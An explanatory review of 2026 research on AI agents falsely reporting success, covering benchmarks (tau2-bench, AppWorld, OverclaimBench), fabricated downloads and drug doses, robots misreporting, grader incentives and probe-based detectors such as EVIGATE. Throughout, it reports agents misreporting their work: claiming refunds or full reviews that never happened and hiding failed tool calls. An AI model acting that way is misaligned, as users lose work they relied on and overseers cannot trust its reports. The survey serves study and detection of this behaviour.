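Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined 9,876 runs of tau2-bench, a test in which language-model agents handle simulated customer-service requests for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. A program checks whether the database ends in the state the task calls for. In one failure, the agent tells a customer it has updated her reservation and refunded $686 to her card, but the database has no record of this.

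The runs came from eight model families, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. The agents succeeded in 8,146 runs and failed in 1,730. Advani sorted the failures by comparing each closing message with two lists of patterns. One list covers claims of completion, such as "successfully" or "all set", and the other covers admissions and handovers, such as "I cannot" or "transferred to a human". A failure counts as a false success if its message matches only the first list, as an honest failure if it matches only the second, and as ambiguous otherwise.

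| Domain | Failed runs | False success | Honest failure | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecoms | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |

These are shares of the failed runs. The 616 false successes make up about 6% of all 9,876 runs. If every successful run also ended with a claim of completion, about 93% of such claims would be true, leaving aside the ambiguous messages. The customer could not tell from the message whether hers was among the 7% that were false.

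When a person labelled 200 of the failures by hand, the labels agreed with the patterns 91.5% of the time. However, the patterns don't check whether the action reported in the message took place. An agent that cancelled the wrong booking and accurately reported the cancellation could count as a false success, although its mistake was about what the customer needed.

The figure for telecoms may be low because the simulated customer can also act on the system and see its state, and so can check the result. In the other two domains, only the agent can change anything. Advani treats this explanation as a hypothesis because only one domain works this way and it has only 15 false successes.

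False successes made up 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 and 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview, a model that writes out its reasoning before it acts. In the runs that ended in false success, the Qwen model tended to reason that the requested action should have worked, without checking whether it had.

### Agents that always report success

Advani repeated the analysis on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated apps for email, payments, music and shopping. An agent finishes each task by writing a status, "success" or "fail", to a database, and automatic tests check what it changed in the apps. The labels therefore don't depend on how the agent words a message. Agents wrote "success" in 1,425 (75.8%) of the 1,879 failed runs with a recorded status. The agents ran on older models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.

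That figure covers only two of the four agent designs in the data. Advani left out the other two because agents that finished under those designs always wrote "success", whatever had happened. The same four families of models sometimes wrote "fail" under the designs that Advani kept, so the constant "success" must come at least partly from how the surrounding program has the model end a run. In the excluded runs, the status showed only that the agent had stopped, not what the model represented about the task.

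In the runs that Advani kept, false success typically followed a series of requests that only read information. Honest failure more often followed repeated attempts to change something, such as placing the same order two or three times. An agent whose order keeps failing has clear evidence that the task isn't done, while an agent that never tried to place the order has no error message to report.

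### Why language-model judges miss false success

Developers often have a second language model read the record of a run and judge whether the agent completed the task. Advani tested five such judges on the customer-service runs with five prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 achieved the best AUROC for telling false successes from real ones, 0.64, when the agent's closing message was removed. Giving the judges the full task specification, which the agent never saw, did not help.

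The judges relied on confident language. Three of them rated runs with claims of completion 0.27 to 0.36 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, than runs with admissions of failure, whatever the outcome. When they compared a failed run that claimed success with one that admitted failure, their AUROC was between 0.18 and 0.30, well below chance. They usually judged the honest agent more likely to have failed.

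On AppWorld, the judges saw only a list of the agent's requests to the apps and tended to treat a longer list as a sign of completion. Advani told them that an agent that only reads data cannot complete a task that requires changes. This raised GPT-4o's AUROC from 0.39 to 0.54 but lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 0.37 to 0.27.

Simple classifiers that count words and pairs of words did much better, with an AUROC of about 0.83 on customer-service tasks they had not seen. When each method could flag 10% of the runs for a person to review, the classifier caught 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge. But half of the classifier's flags were false alarms, and its AUROC dropped to about 0.7 when Advani trained it on airline tasks and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse. It had learned how false successes are usually worded in one line of business and, like the judges,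 did not check the database.

All five judges date from 2024 and 2025, so newer models may do better.

### Reviews that leave files unread

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, compared agents' reports with logs of their actions. Their test, OverclaimBench, has five tasks in which an agent must review a collection of files, such as turning a software team's backlog into a plan, vetting a set of mathematical proofs, or auditing the security of a billing service. The tools worked, and all the files fitted within the amount of text each model can take in at once. The researchers prompted the agent to report how it had scoped its review.

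Twelve models did each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three tasks involving code. Smyth and colleagues counted a file as touched if the agent had seen at least one line that appears in no other file, even in search results. Even by this lenient standard, agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of the 1,140 runs. The agent explicitly claimed a full review in 52.8% of these incomplete runs, did not mention the gap in 27.5%, and admitted the gap in 19.6%. Smyth and colleagues call the first two kinds of report misleading, and together they account for 80.4% of the incomplete runs.

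The table gives the results of 100 runs for each of five models.

| Model | Touched every file | Admitted a gap | Did not mention the gap | Claimed a full review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 47 | 13 | 1 | 39 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39 | 25 | 0 | 36 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41 | 3 | 22 | 34 |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 22 | 3 | 31 | 44 |
| Grok-4.6 | 18 | 20 | 54 | 8 |

Grok-4.6's reports seldom included a false claim of a full review, but when a review was incomplete, they usually omitted that fact. Counting only false statements would therefore make Grok-4.6 look like the most honest of these models.

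A language model, Claude Opus 4.8, sorted the reports into these categories. This was an easier task than the one Advani's judges had, because Smyth and colleagues gave the model a list of the files that the agent had and had not touched, and it only had to compare the report with that list.

Smyth and colleagues count a report as an overclaim if it contradicts the log, regardless of how good the review was. They don't infer whether the agent meant to mislead anyone, lost track of its work or produced a stock phrase. But the agent's context included the record of which files it had opened, so it had the evidence needed for an accurate report. A customer-service agent, by contrast, may have had no evidence that its change had failed.

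Smyth and colleagues planted one to four defects in each collection of files to measure how many an incomplete review would miss. Agents missed 32.4% of the defects when they had touched every file, 58.2% when they falsely claimed to have done a full review, and 76.8% when they admitted a gap. The false claim itself therefore doesn't explain the missed defects. Agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time if they had seen all the lines needed to identify it, and 1.8% of the time if they hadn't. With an honest report, though, the user knows to have the other files checked.

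Agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a full review about as often as those that had read nearly all of it. In a further 1,200 runs with six models, Smyth and colleagues either required or prohibited subagents, extra copies of a model that each take on part of a job. Requiring subagents led to more complete reviews, but 83% to 100% of the reviews that were still incomplete were misleading, depending on the model.

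These rates should not be applied to everyday work. Smyth and colleagues made the collections large and scattered the evidence, partly because simpler collections didn't reliably lead to overclaiming, and they refined the tasks mainly by testing Claude Opus. For evidence from ordinary use, they cite Tang and colleagues' study of 20,574 coding sessions. Inaccurate reports by agents about their own work made up 22.58% of the episodes of misaligned behaviour in that study, not 22.58% of all sessions.

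### Failures that agents encounter and do not report

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, gave 11 models 200 tasks with everyday obstacles, such as a tool that could not open a file or a document that did not exist. When agents could not open the file, they answered without mentioning the problem in 62.5% of tasks on average, ranging from 27.5% for GPT-4.1 to 97.5% for Kimi K2. In another set of tasks, agents had to download and use a document but had no download tool. They failed to report this in 72% of cases. In 22%, they wrote the document themselves and saved it as if they had downloaded it. Guo and colleagues did not count a case as fabrication if the report or the document contained any hint that the content was invented.

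In one medical task, the agent could not find a drug's dose in its sources but gave a specific number anyway, with a plausible explanation. Logs from similar runs contain lines such as "Dose found: None" just before a confident answer. In these runs, the agent's working record included the result of the failed search when the agent wrote its report.

Guo and colleagues call this deception, but a report meets their definition if it makes the task look more successful than the log shows. As with overclaiming, the agent doesn't have to intend to mislead.

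The form of the request strongly affected whether agents reported failures. Many tasks required an answer in a fixed format, such as multiple choice, which leaves no obvious place to mention an unreadable file. Removing this requirement reduced the share of unreported failures by 22 to 40 percentage points in the three models that Guo and colleagues tested. Instructing the agent not to guess and to report any problems lowered the share from 64–83% to 25–50%. So in many of these tasks, the agents could report the failure but did so only when the instructions encouraged it.

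GPT-5 never concealed the failure when the document it had to download did not exist. Guo and colleagues suggest this is because OpenAI took specific measures against deception. But when GPT-5 could not open a file, it failed to mention this in 62.5% of tasks, so any such training seems to have carried over only partly.

### Robots that report too soon or not at all

Shaji, Huppertz and colleagues (2026), in *From Language to Action*, had four language models control a simulated robot that put objects on a shelf and then swapped a mug and a cube. Each model ended a task by recording whether it had succeeded. DeepSeek V3.1 recorded a success every time, although it failed about a quarter of its 306 attempts at the swap. GPT-4.1 and Qwen3 Coder also recorded successes for tasks they had failed. Claude Sonnet 4 did not, but it had only 34 attempts and never failed. The study used compressed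 versions of DeepSeek and Qwen, which may have made them less reliable.

Sometimes a model refused to start a task because it judged the task already finished. The robot also saved its verdicts in a memory it could search before later tasks. Shaji and colleagues suspect that false verdicts in this memory are one reason past experience did not consistently help. They describe each verdict as what the model believed, but it is a completion report. A model can write "success" without having represented where the mug is.

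An agent can also make the opposite error and carry on after achieving the goal. In Chen and colleagues' simulated houses, Doubao-Seed-1.8 and InternVL3.5-38B reached the goal about equally often, but Doubao correctly reported 92% of the goals it achieved and InternVL only 44%. The difference was largest in one of the simplest tasks, clicking on an object already in view. Doubao clicked on the right object in 76.8% of episodes and InternVL in 79.2%, but when a correct report was also required, their success rates were 75.2% and 16.0%.

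Other models reported completion too readily. Claude Sonnet 4 ended 69.9% of its episodes with a false report, and GPT-5.4 ended 54.0% that way. Counting only the achieved goals that go unreported misses this error. Claude Sonnet 4 reached the goal in 25.2% of episodes, and both reached it and reported it correctly in 21.1%, a gap of only 4.1 percentage points. On tasks that require the robot to change something, a model that always reported success would have no gap.

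When models correctly reported an achieved goal, they did so within one or two steps on average. If InternVL were merely slow to register success, we would expect many late reports as well as missing ones.

Chen and colleagues then tested whether these errors came from trouble moving around, which can use up the limited number of steps. After each action, they told the model if the robot was too far from an object to use it or something had blocked its path. Neither signal indicates whether the goal is met. The table shows the changes in percentage points.

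| Model | Goal reached | Goal reached and correctly reported | False reports | No report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +13.9 | +13.0 | −9.2 | −4.6 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | +12.1 | +12.6 | −4.6 | −8.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +2.7 | +0.9 | −23.0 | +8.5 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | −0.6 | +1.5 | −4.0 | +0.7 |

Models that were already good at reporting achieved goals, such as Gemini and Doubao, reached more goals and reported nearly all of the additional ones. Claude Sonnet 4 made far fewer false reports, but its number of correct reports barely rose, and it ran out of steps more often. InternVL ran into fewer blocked paths, 7.4 per episode instead of 11.9, but it was no more likely to end an episode with a report. In these models, navigating a house and registering that a task is finished seem to be partly separate abilities. All the tests used one simulator that requires a report, so a robot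 that only has to stop might behave differently.

### No check, a wrong check or a habit

Some agents report success without having checked anything. On AppWorld, many of the agents that falsely reported success had only read information. In the robot tests, 65% to 88% of false success claims, depending on the model, came when the robot had made no progress towards the goal. Chen and colleagues note that the model may have misjudged the situation or may simply use the report to end the episode, but their tests cannot distinguish the two.

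Other agents check and get the wrong answer. In one set of tasks, the robot only had to look at an object and report its state, such as open or closed. Claude Sonnet 4 completed 45.6% of these tasks with a correct report. An agent can also rely on another agent's faulty check. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Opus 5 sometimes passes on claims from subagents without verifying them. A model may also judge its own work too generously, as Khullar and colleagues found for fixes to software bugs.

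An agent can also report completion out of habit, or just to end the task. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt draws mostly on his own experience with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. His agents often stopped long tasks early and claimed to have finished, so he let them exit only by writing a sentence confirming that they had thoroughly completed the task and gone through a checklist. They sometimes wrote the sentence when it was false. If an agent can end a run only by making a particular statement, the statement may show only that the agent is ending the run.

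Greenblatt also found that when he asked an agent whether it had completed the full instructions, it typically answered immediately that it had not. In another case, a script for setting up new machines produced error messages, but the agent reported that the job was done. When he later asked about the problem, it could tell him that the script had failed. These agents could evidently tell from their context that the work was incomplete or had failed. But a direct question can prompt an agent to check, so they may not have noticed this when they wrote their reports. Greenblatt is unsure how available the knowledge was before he asked.

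### How training can reward apparent success

Greenblatt almost never sees an agent express doubt about the quality of its own work. Carelessness alone would probably lead agents to report failure after succeeding about as readily as they report success after failing. He calls the agents' behavior "apparent-success-seeking" and thinks its main cause is how graders score hard-to-check tasks during reinforcement learning. He suspects it reflects a collection of habits and motives that did well in training, and doesn't think the agents are carrying out a plan to deceive.

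An example with invented numbers shows how training could favour false reports of completion. Suppose an agent has left part of a job undone. If it claims to have finished, it gets 1 point if the grader misses the gap and 0 if the grader notices it. If it admits the gap, it gets half a point. If the grader notices 30% of such gaps, a false claim earns 0.7 points on average, so training favours it over an admission. Admitting the gap earns more only if the grader notices more than half of such gaps. The developer could also give more points for admissions, but if an admission earned as much as finished work, the agent would have no reason to finish.

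The judges that Advani tested would be poor graders because they rated honest reports of failure below false claims of success. Training agents on their scores would probably make confident closing messages more common.

Smyth and colleagues suggest, but did not test, two ways in which training could lead to overclaiming. One is specification gaming, as in the example, where the grader can't distinguish a convincing summary from completed work. The other is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent learns a goal that matches the intended one only in training. If all the training tasks were easy enough for the agent to do everything it reported, doing the work and claiming to have done it would always have earned the same reward. The difference would show only later, on long and tedious tasks. A better grader would help with specification gaming. Fixing goal misgeneralisation would also require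 harder training tasks, so that agents sometimes fall short and the grader can reward those that admit it.

The experiment by Højmark and colleagues is more direct evidence, because what OpenAI's o3 believed about its grader strongly affected whether it kept a promise to be honest. This supports the training explanation for one model on coding tasks, but it does not show that the same cause explains the unread files or the false refunds.

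Smyth and colleagues report that OpenAI attributed o3's false claims about its own actions to graders that rewarded attempts for looking successful. OpenAI responded by training models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure. The three GPT-5.6 models, released after this change, were still misleading in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. Nobody ran the same test on versions without this training, so the result doesn't show whether it helped. Impossible tasks also differ from long ones, because an agent that can't open a file gets an error message, while an agent that has read 30 of 40 files gets no signal that anything is wrong.

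Developers now test their own models for false reports of completion. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic's system cards for its Claude 5 models (published documents on a new model's abilities and risks) include a score for "false completion claims". OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours seen in coding work.

### What a false report leaves open

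The training explanation covers how agents came to give false reports, but it is compatible with very different internal states. Suppose three lamp robots each stop while the lamp is off and report that it is on. The first never looked at the lamp and has no belief about whether it is on. The second mistook a sunlit shade for a lit one. The third registered that the lamp is off, but its report doesn't depend on what it registered. Training that rewards confident reports could have produced any of them.

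The robots give identical reports, so the owner needs further tests to tell them apart. She could close the curtains before the robot stops, so that an unlit shade looks dark, or give it another job that needs light.

| State behind the false report | Report if the curtains are closed | Behaviour when the next job needs light |
|---|---|---|
| No belief about the lamp | still "on" | starts the job without trying the lamp |
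| False belief that the lamp is on | "off" | starts the job without trying the lamp |
| True belief that the lamp is off, with no effect on the report | still "on" | tries the lamp first |

Each state bears differently on whether agents need a belief that the goal is met. The robot that never looked shows that an agent can stop without such a belief, but may stop at the wrong time. The robot that mistook the shade has the belief and needs a better view of the lamp. The third robot's problem is the link between what it represents and what it reports, so a better camera would not help. Someone who thinks agents need beliefs and someone who thinks a signal is enough could both cite the same rate of false reports in support.

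Of the evidence in these studies, the logs from Guo and colleagues come closest to showing the third state, because the agent had just written that it had found nothing. But what an agent writes in a log doesn't necessarily determine its next step. Asking an agent afterwards may also change its state, which is one reason some researchers use probes to detect reports that conflict with a model's internal activations.

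True reports are just as ambiguous. If an agent always writes "success" and a developer raises its success rate from 75% to 95%, the accuracy of its reports also rises from 75% to 95%, even though the way it registers that a task is done hasn't changed.

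## Whether agents carry an internal record of success and act on it

An agent's report may not reveal what the agent has registered, so researchers look for a record of success or failure in its network's activations. Probes can often detect from these activations whether the last step worked. It is harder to show that the network uses this information to decide when to stop.

### A Wi-Fi switch that stays off

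Suppose a phone agent has to turn on the Wi-Fi. It taps the switch, but the tap has no effect. The agent's log lists the tap and then a note that it has completed the task, while the description of the current screen lists the switch as "Off". The model that chooses the next action assigns a probability of 0.65 to stopping, so the agent declares the task done. But a probe that was trained on other tasks and reads the same model's activations gives a probability of 0.00 that the tap worked.

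*Claim Laundering* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to introduce a problem with decision models. A decision model receives a description of a situation and a list of options, and returns a probability for each option in a single pass, without writing any text. This makes it fast enough, and uses little enough compute, for the many small choices an agent faces, such as whether to stop or carry on. The description contains the goal, the agent's record of its own actions and the latest observation. If an action fails silently, the record and the observation can conflict.

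To find out which of them determines the decision, the researchers made five versions of each situation. In every case, the step should finish the task or a necessary part of it.

| Version | Action in the log | Observation | Claim of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Done | yes | the step worked | no |
| Done, with claim | yes | the step worked | yes |
| Not yet tried | no | unchanged | no |
| Failed | yes | unchanged | no |
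| Failed, with claim | yes | unchanged | yes |

"Done" and "Failed" differ only in the observation, so comparing a model's decisions between them isolates the observation's effect. "Failed" and "Not yet tried" differ only in the logged action, and the two failed versions differ only in the claim. The 6,175 situations came from real Android screens from 245 apps, described in text; ALFWorld, a text-based household simulation; and WebShop, a simulated online shop. The models could declare the task complete on Android, move on to the next subgoal in ALFWorld, or buy the product in WebShop.

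Four models took the tests in all three settings. When a step failed but came with a claim of success, they stopped, moved on or made a purchase in 53% to 100% of cases. The table shows the results for phones, and its last three columns give the average factor by which each input multiplied the probability of declaring the task complete.

| Model | Wrong stops after a claimed success | Screen shows success | Action in the log | Claim of success |
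|---|---|---|---|---|
| decider-4b | 95% | 1.05 | 3.0 | 2.2 |
| Kev-4B | 96% | 1.09 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| decider-12b | 84% | 1.23 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| Jev | 88% | 1.84 | 10.1 | 2.6 |

In all 12 combinations of model and setting, the logged action or the claim had a larger average effect than the observation. Once the record contained a false claim, changing the observation from failure to success multiplied the probability by at most 1.27.

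The claims in these tests were fixed sentences, so to get more realistic records, Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues had a language model summarise 200 failed steps on phones, using a standard phone agent's instructions and the screens before and after each step. In 78 cases, the summary reported success although the screen had not changed. Three decision models then declared the task complete in 77% to 94% of those cases, compared with 26% to 48% when the summary was accurate. The general-purpose language model underlying decider-4b and Kev-4B had the same bias, so the bias did not come from training for fast decisions.

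### What a probe can read

A model might stop wrongly because it has failed to take in what is on the screen. To check this, the researchers trained linear probes on the activations at the position where each model produces its answer. The probes had to predict whether the step had taken effect, in apps, household tasks and shopping goals that were not in their training data. Across all the versions, they reached an AUROC of 0.77 to 1.00. The table covers only situations with a claim of success, where the wording of the record gives no clue. It compares each probe with the model's own probability of stopping, moving on or buying. (Jev is missing because outsiders cannot read its activations.)

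| Model | Phones: output | Phones: probe | ALFWorld: output | ALFWorld: probe | WebShop: output | WebShop: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| decider-4b | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.54 | 1.00 |
| Kev-4B | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.65 | 1.00 |
| decider-12b | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 1.00 |

The probes' perfect scores in ALFWorld and WebShop may reflect little more than familiar wording in the input. A failed action in ALFWorld produces the message "Nothing happens.", and a failed selection in WebShop leaves the option marked as unselected. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues point out that a classifier given only the input text also reaches 1.00 in both settings.

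The phone situations are the most informative test because the failure is only implicit in a long list of buttons and labels. Across all of them, a classifier that counted words on the screen reached 0.59, while the probes reached 0.77 to 0.80. The classifier was not given the goal, so the probes' advantage may come partly from the networks comparing the screen with the goal, which a representation of the goal condition would require. The advantage was small in the smallest models. For one with 0.8 billion parameters, the probe reached 0.64 and the model's own output reached 0.59, a difference that could be due to chance.

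### How the record outweighs the screen

The researchers then used activation patching to find the layer at which each input starts to affect the decision. They took two runs that differed in a single input, such as the claim, and copied one layer's activation at the decision position from one run into the other. They then measured how much of the difference in output this restored. If copying layer 24's activation restores 60% of the difference, then 60% of that input's effect has reached the decision position by that layer.

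In decider-4b, which has 32 layers, patching before layer 16 had no effect. At layer 24, 60% of the observation's effect had arrived on phones and 72% in ALFWorld, but only 25% and 21% of the claim's effect. By layer 30, the claim's effect had reached 62% on phones and 46% in ALFWorld.

These are shares of each input's own effect, so they measure when an input takes effect, not how much weight it has. On phones, the screen had very little effect on decider-4b's output, and the late layers don't seem to erase that effect. In the larger decider-12b, 95% of the screen's effect on phones was present by layer 42 of 48, along with 85% of the claim's. The record outweighs the screen because it contributes more to the output. Most of what the probe can read about the screen never affects the decision.

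Deleting the record is a poor remedy. Without it, decider-4b failed to stop in 93% of the phone cases where the task was complete. The record contains information about earlier steps that the current screen doesn't show.

A belief state would use both, weighting each by its reliability. Suppose that 70% of taps work, that a claim of success follows every tap that works and 39% of those that fail, and that the screen shows the wrong state 2% of the time. After a claim of success, the probability that the tap worked is

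0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.39) ≈ 0.86

If the screen then shows "Off", the probability falls to 0.11, and an agent with this belief would tap the switch again. The first two figures and the last are invented, but any reasonable values give a similar result, because a screen is much more reliable than a note.

### A veto built on the probe

Since the middle layers contain a better signal than the output, Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues built a veto, called EVIGATE, that reads those layers directly. When the model proposes to stop, move on or buy, EVIGATE blocks the decision if the probe's estimate that the last step worked is below a threshold. The agent then takes the best remaining option. On a sample of the phone situations, decider-4b wrongly stopped after 25% of failed steps with the veto and 78% without it. But the veto also blocked 27% of correct stops.

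A veto helps only if the agent then does something better, so the researchers also ran complete agents. They made 30% of the relevant actions fail silently in ALFWorld and WebShop, and 40% of first attempts in a text simulation of a phone. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed.

| Condition | Phone simulation | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| No veto | 77.2 | 42.5 | 8.5 |
| Random vetoes at a similar rate | 77.6 | 58.2 | 4.5 |
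| Asking the model whether the step worked | 83.2 | 61.2 | 7.0 |
| EVIGATE, trained on the constructed versions | not run | 58.2 | 2.5 |
| EVIGATE, trained on states from the target setting | 82.4 | 61.2 | 13.5 |

In ALFWorld, about 80% of the decisions that EVIGATE checked came after a real failure, so blocking almost any of them helped, and EVIGATE's advantage over random vetoes could be due to chance. In WebShop, EVIGATE did 9 points better than random vetoes, so it mattered which purchases it blocked. Success in WebShop remained low partly because the agent often did other things after a veto instead of selecting the missing option.

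Asking the model whether the step had worked did as well as EVIGATE in the phone simulation and ALFWorld, where failures are easy to see. It did not help in WebShop, although a probe could read the answer perfectly there. Information can therefore be readable in a model's activations even when the model cannot reliably report it.

The probe also transferred poorly to the live WebShop agent. A version of EVIGATE trained on the constructed situations blocked 95% of the agent's purchases and left it worse off than with no veto. Live records contain a written thought at each step and different sequences of pages, and the probe had apparently learned what failure looks like only in the constructed situations. A few hundred labelled states from the live agent solved the problem. Because the signal depends on the setting, it is less like a belief by Herrmann and Levinstein's standard of uniformity.

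EVIGATE is an outside program, so the network still doesn't use the signal when making its own choice. Further training can make it do so. After training on 2,755 phone situations labelled by whether the step had worked, decider-4b wrongly stopped after 47% of claimed successes in unfamiliar apps, down from 91%. A screen showing success multiplied the probability of stopping by 3.8, up from 1.02, and a claim hardly affected it. But the model's error rate didn't improve in ALFWorld and WebShop, because it had learned to use phone screens rather than a general rule that observations should override claims. Adding 1,000 situations from each of the other settings almost eliminated the errors there. The researchers tested this training only on prepared situations, not in live agents.

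### Predicting false reports and eventual success

In *MCAIR*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2026) studied language models that carry out a whole task and write the final report, whereas a decision model only chooses among options. They used the tasks with missing files and unavailable sources from Guo and colleagues' study of unreported failures, and added similar tasks that agents could complete. In 940 of the 3,210 runs by Qwen3-14B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma3-12B-it, the model reported a completion that the run did not support.

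The probe uses the activations for the last token of the model's input at each step. It combines those from the first step, an average over the last two or three steps before the report, and those from the report itself. For comparison, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2 judged the same runs, with access to the files and varying amounts of the agent's record.

| Agent | Best AUROC by a judge | AUROC of the probe |
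|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.844 | 0.923 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.825 | 0.909 |
| Gemma3-12B-it | 0.838 | 0.934 |

The probe was trained on labelled runs of the same kinds of task, which gave it an advantage over general-purpose judges. It also gave higher risk scores to runs that ended in false reports before the agent had written the report. When the risk passed 0.5, a program prompted the agent to check its progress against its evidence. With neutral instructions, this reduced false reports from 73.6% to 16.4% of runs for Qwen3-8B, and from 57.9% to 19.3% for Gemma. The prompts also helped when the agent already had instructions to be honest. The main comparisons were with other instructions, not with checks at random moments, so it is unclear how much the timing contributed.

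A perfect score on this test would not reveal a record of success. The test groups completed tasks with honest admissions of failure, since both have accurate reports. An agent that registered its failure could hold the same record of the outcome whether it then admitted the failure or hid it. The probe has to distinguish admitted failures from hidden ones, so it must detect something else, such as how the model is about to describe its work.

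In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026) tried to predict whether a coding agent would succeed. They tested two Qwen2.5-Coder models and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B on tasks involving Linux commands (Bash), database queries (SQL) and short Python programs. One of their methods measures how the model's activations change from step to step. The other averages the activations at the end of each action and trains a probe on the result. They compared these with methods that use only the probabilities the model gave to the words it wrote. The table gives the AUROC for the largest model, which has 14 billion parameters.

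| Method | Bash | SQL | Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average word probability | 0.627 | 0.624 | 0.555 |
| Pattern of word probabilities over the run | 0.743 | 0.743 | 0.655 |
| Movement of activations | 0.761 | 0.771 | 0.646 |
| Activations at the end of actions | 0.814 | 0.842 | 0.711 |

In each of the nine combinations of model and task type, one of the two methods based on activations did best. However, the probe leaves out the step in which the agent submits its work. This prevents it from relying on the wording of the submission, but it also means the results provide little evidence about the moment when the agent stops.

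In *From Actions to Understanding*, Kaur, Padhi and colleagues (2026) labelled each step of a Llama-2-7B agent's run as a success or a failure by sampling several continuations from that step and averaging their final rewards. Probes could usually distinguish high-reward steps from low-reward ones, with accuracies of 60% to 95% in ALFWorld. (All the ALFWorld accuracies are multiples of 5%, which suggests test sets of only about 20 steps.) But the label is a value, an estimate of future reward, so it can be high before the goal is met. Pushing the agent's activations towards "success" at one early step raised its accuracy by only 1.1%.

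### Hard tasks and failing runs

*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) explains a further problem with predictions of eventual success, using two programming tasks that the same agent attempted ten times each. The agent solved one task nine times and the other once. A predictor could ignore the runs themselves and give every attempt its task's failure rate, 0.1 or 0.9.

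The 20 runs include ten failures and ten successes, which make 100 pairs of one failure and one success. In 81 pairs, the failure comes from the hard task and the success from the easy one, and the predictor ranks them correctly. In one pair the tasks are reversed, and the predictor ranks them wrongly. In the other 18, both runs come from the same task and get equal scores, so each pair counts as half. The AUROC is therefore (81 + 9) / 100 = 0.90. Within either task it is 0.50, because the predictor gives successes and failures the same score.

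With more tasks, the pooled score depends even less on comparisons within a task. In Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues' data, less than 0.07% of the pairs were within a task. The table shows results for about 80,000 runs by agents built on Llama 3 models. The predictor used only the agent's visible behaviour up to the given turn.

| Information used | AUROC across all tasks | AUROC within a task |
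|---|---|---|
| First 2 turns | 0.644 | 0.517 |
| First 5 turns | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| First 10 turns | 0.722 | 0.599 |
| First 20 turns | 0.746 | 0.653 |
| Failure rate of the task, without looking at the run | 0.945 | 0.500 |

They also trained probes on the activations of two newer models, each of which had attempted 500 programming tasks ten times. After one to ten turns, the probes' average AUROC within a task was only 0.513 for one model and 0.509 for the other. The same probes identified the agent's software project almost perfectly, so the method was working. For the first model, the data rule out an AUROC of about 0.55 or more, but not a weaker signal.

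This criticism applies most directly to the study by Mammen and colleagues. They ran each model once per task, so their data cannot be used to compare attempts at the same task. Their probe may have learned which database questions are hard, and they did not compare it with a predictor given only the question.

The criticism partly applies to Xu and colleagues' probe for false reports. All the false reports came from tasks that agents could not complete as instructed, so a probe could do fairly well just by recognising such tasks. If half of the accurate reports came from solvable tasks, that alone would give an AUROC of 0.75. The probe's risk score for Qwen3-8B was high from early in the run, and leaving out the first step lowered the AUROC for all three models. Both results would fit a probe that partly recognises the task. But agents also gave honest reports on the unsolvable tasks, so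 recognising the task is probably not enough to explain AUROCs above 0.9.

The probes in *Claim Laundering* avoid the problem because each situation contributes two versions in which the step worked and three in which it did not, so knowing the task doesn't help to distinguish them. Success was also easier to detect there, because the outcome, such as whether the Wi-Fi is on, is already settled when the agent decides to stop. An agent that has spent ten turns fixing a bug may not have written the fix yet, so there is no success for it to register. A network could therefore contain no early sign of how a run will end and still register success clearly when it happens.

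Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues also qualify their conclusion. They describe the early signal as weak rather than absent, and found that it grew stronger later in a run. Across 17 models, failures were harder to predict in more capable agents, possibly because these agents correct the failures they detect and the remaining ones leave fewer signs.

### When a model has the facts and acts against them

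Researchers can also ask a model questions to test whether it uses the information it has. In *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) gave 18 models nearly 20,000 situations and asked them to choose the next action. They asked separately about facts of the same situations, such as whether the last action had succeeded. For the six most accurate models, 73% to 85% of wrong actions came in situations where the model answered every factual question correctly.

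Some of these errors may have come from facts the researchers didn't ask about, or from choosing the wrong next subgoal, so the researchers constructed situations in which the facts they asked about fully determined the right action. Models that got every fact right, and chose perfectly when given only the facts, still did 20 to 45 points worse when they had to work from the full record. A short program that combined the models' own factual answers chose the right action at least 96% of the time. The models could evidently supply the facts when asked, but often did not combine them to choose the right action.

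Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, tried to measure this gap from a model's activations. They had gpt-oss-20b move through a small grid, where it had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. Probes estimated from its activations where it was and whether it had the key, which gives a probability for each possible state. The researchers also inferred how much the model valued each state from the moves it made. The belief–action gap is the value it lost by not making the best move under its own estimated belief:

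gap = max over moves a of E[value after a] − E[value after the chosen move]

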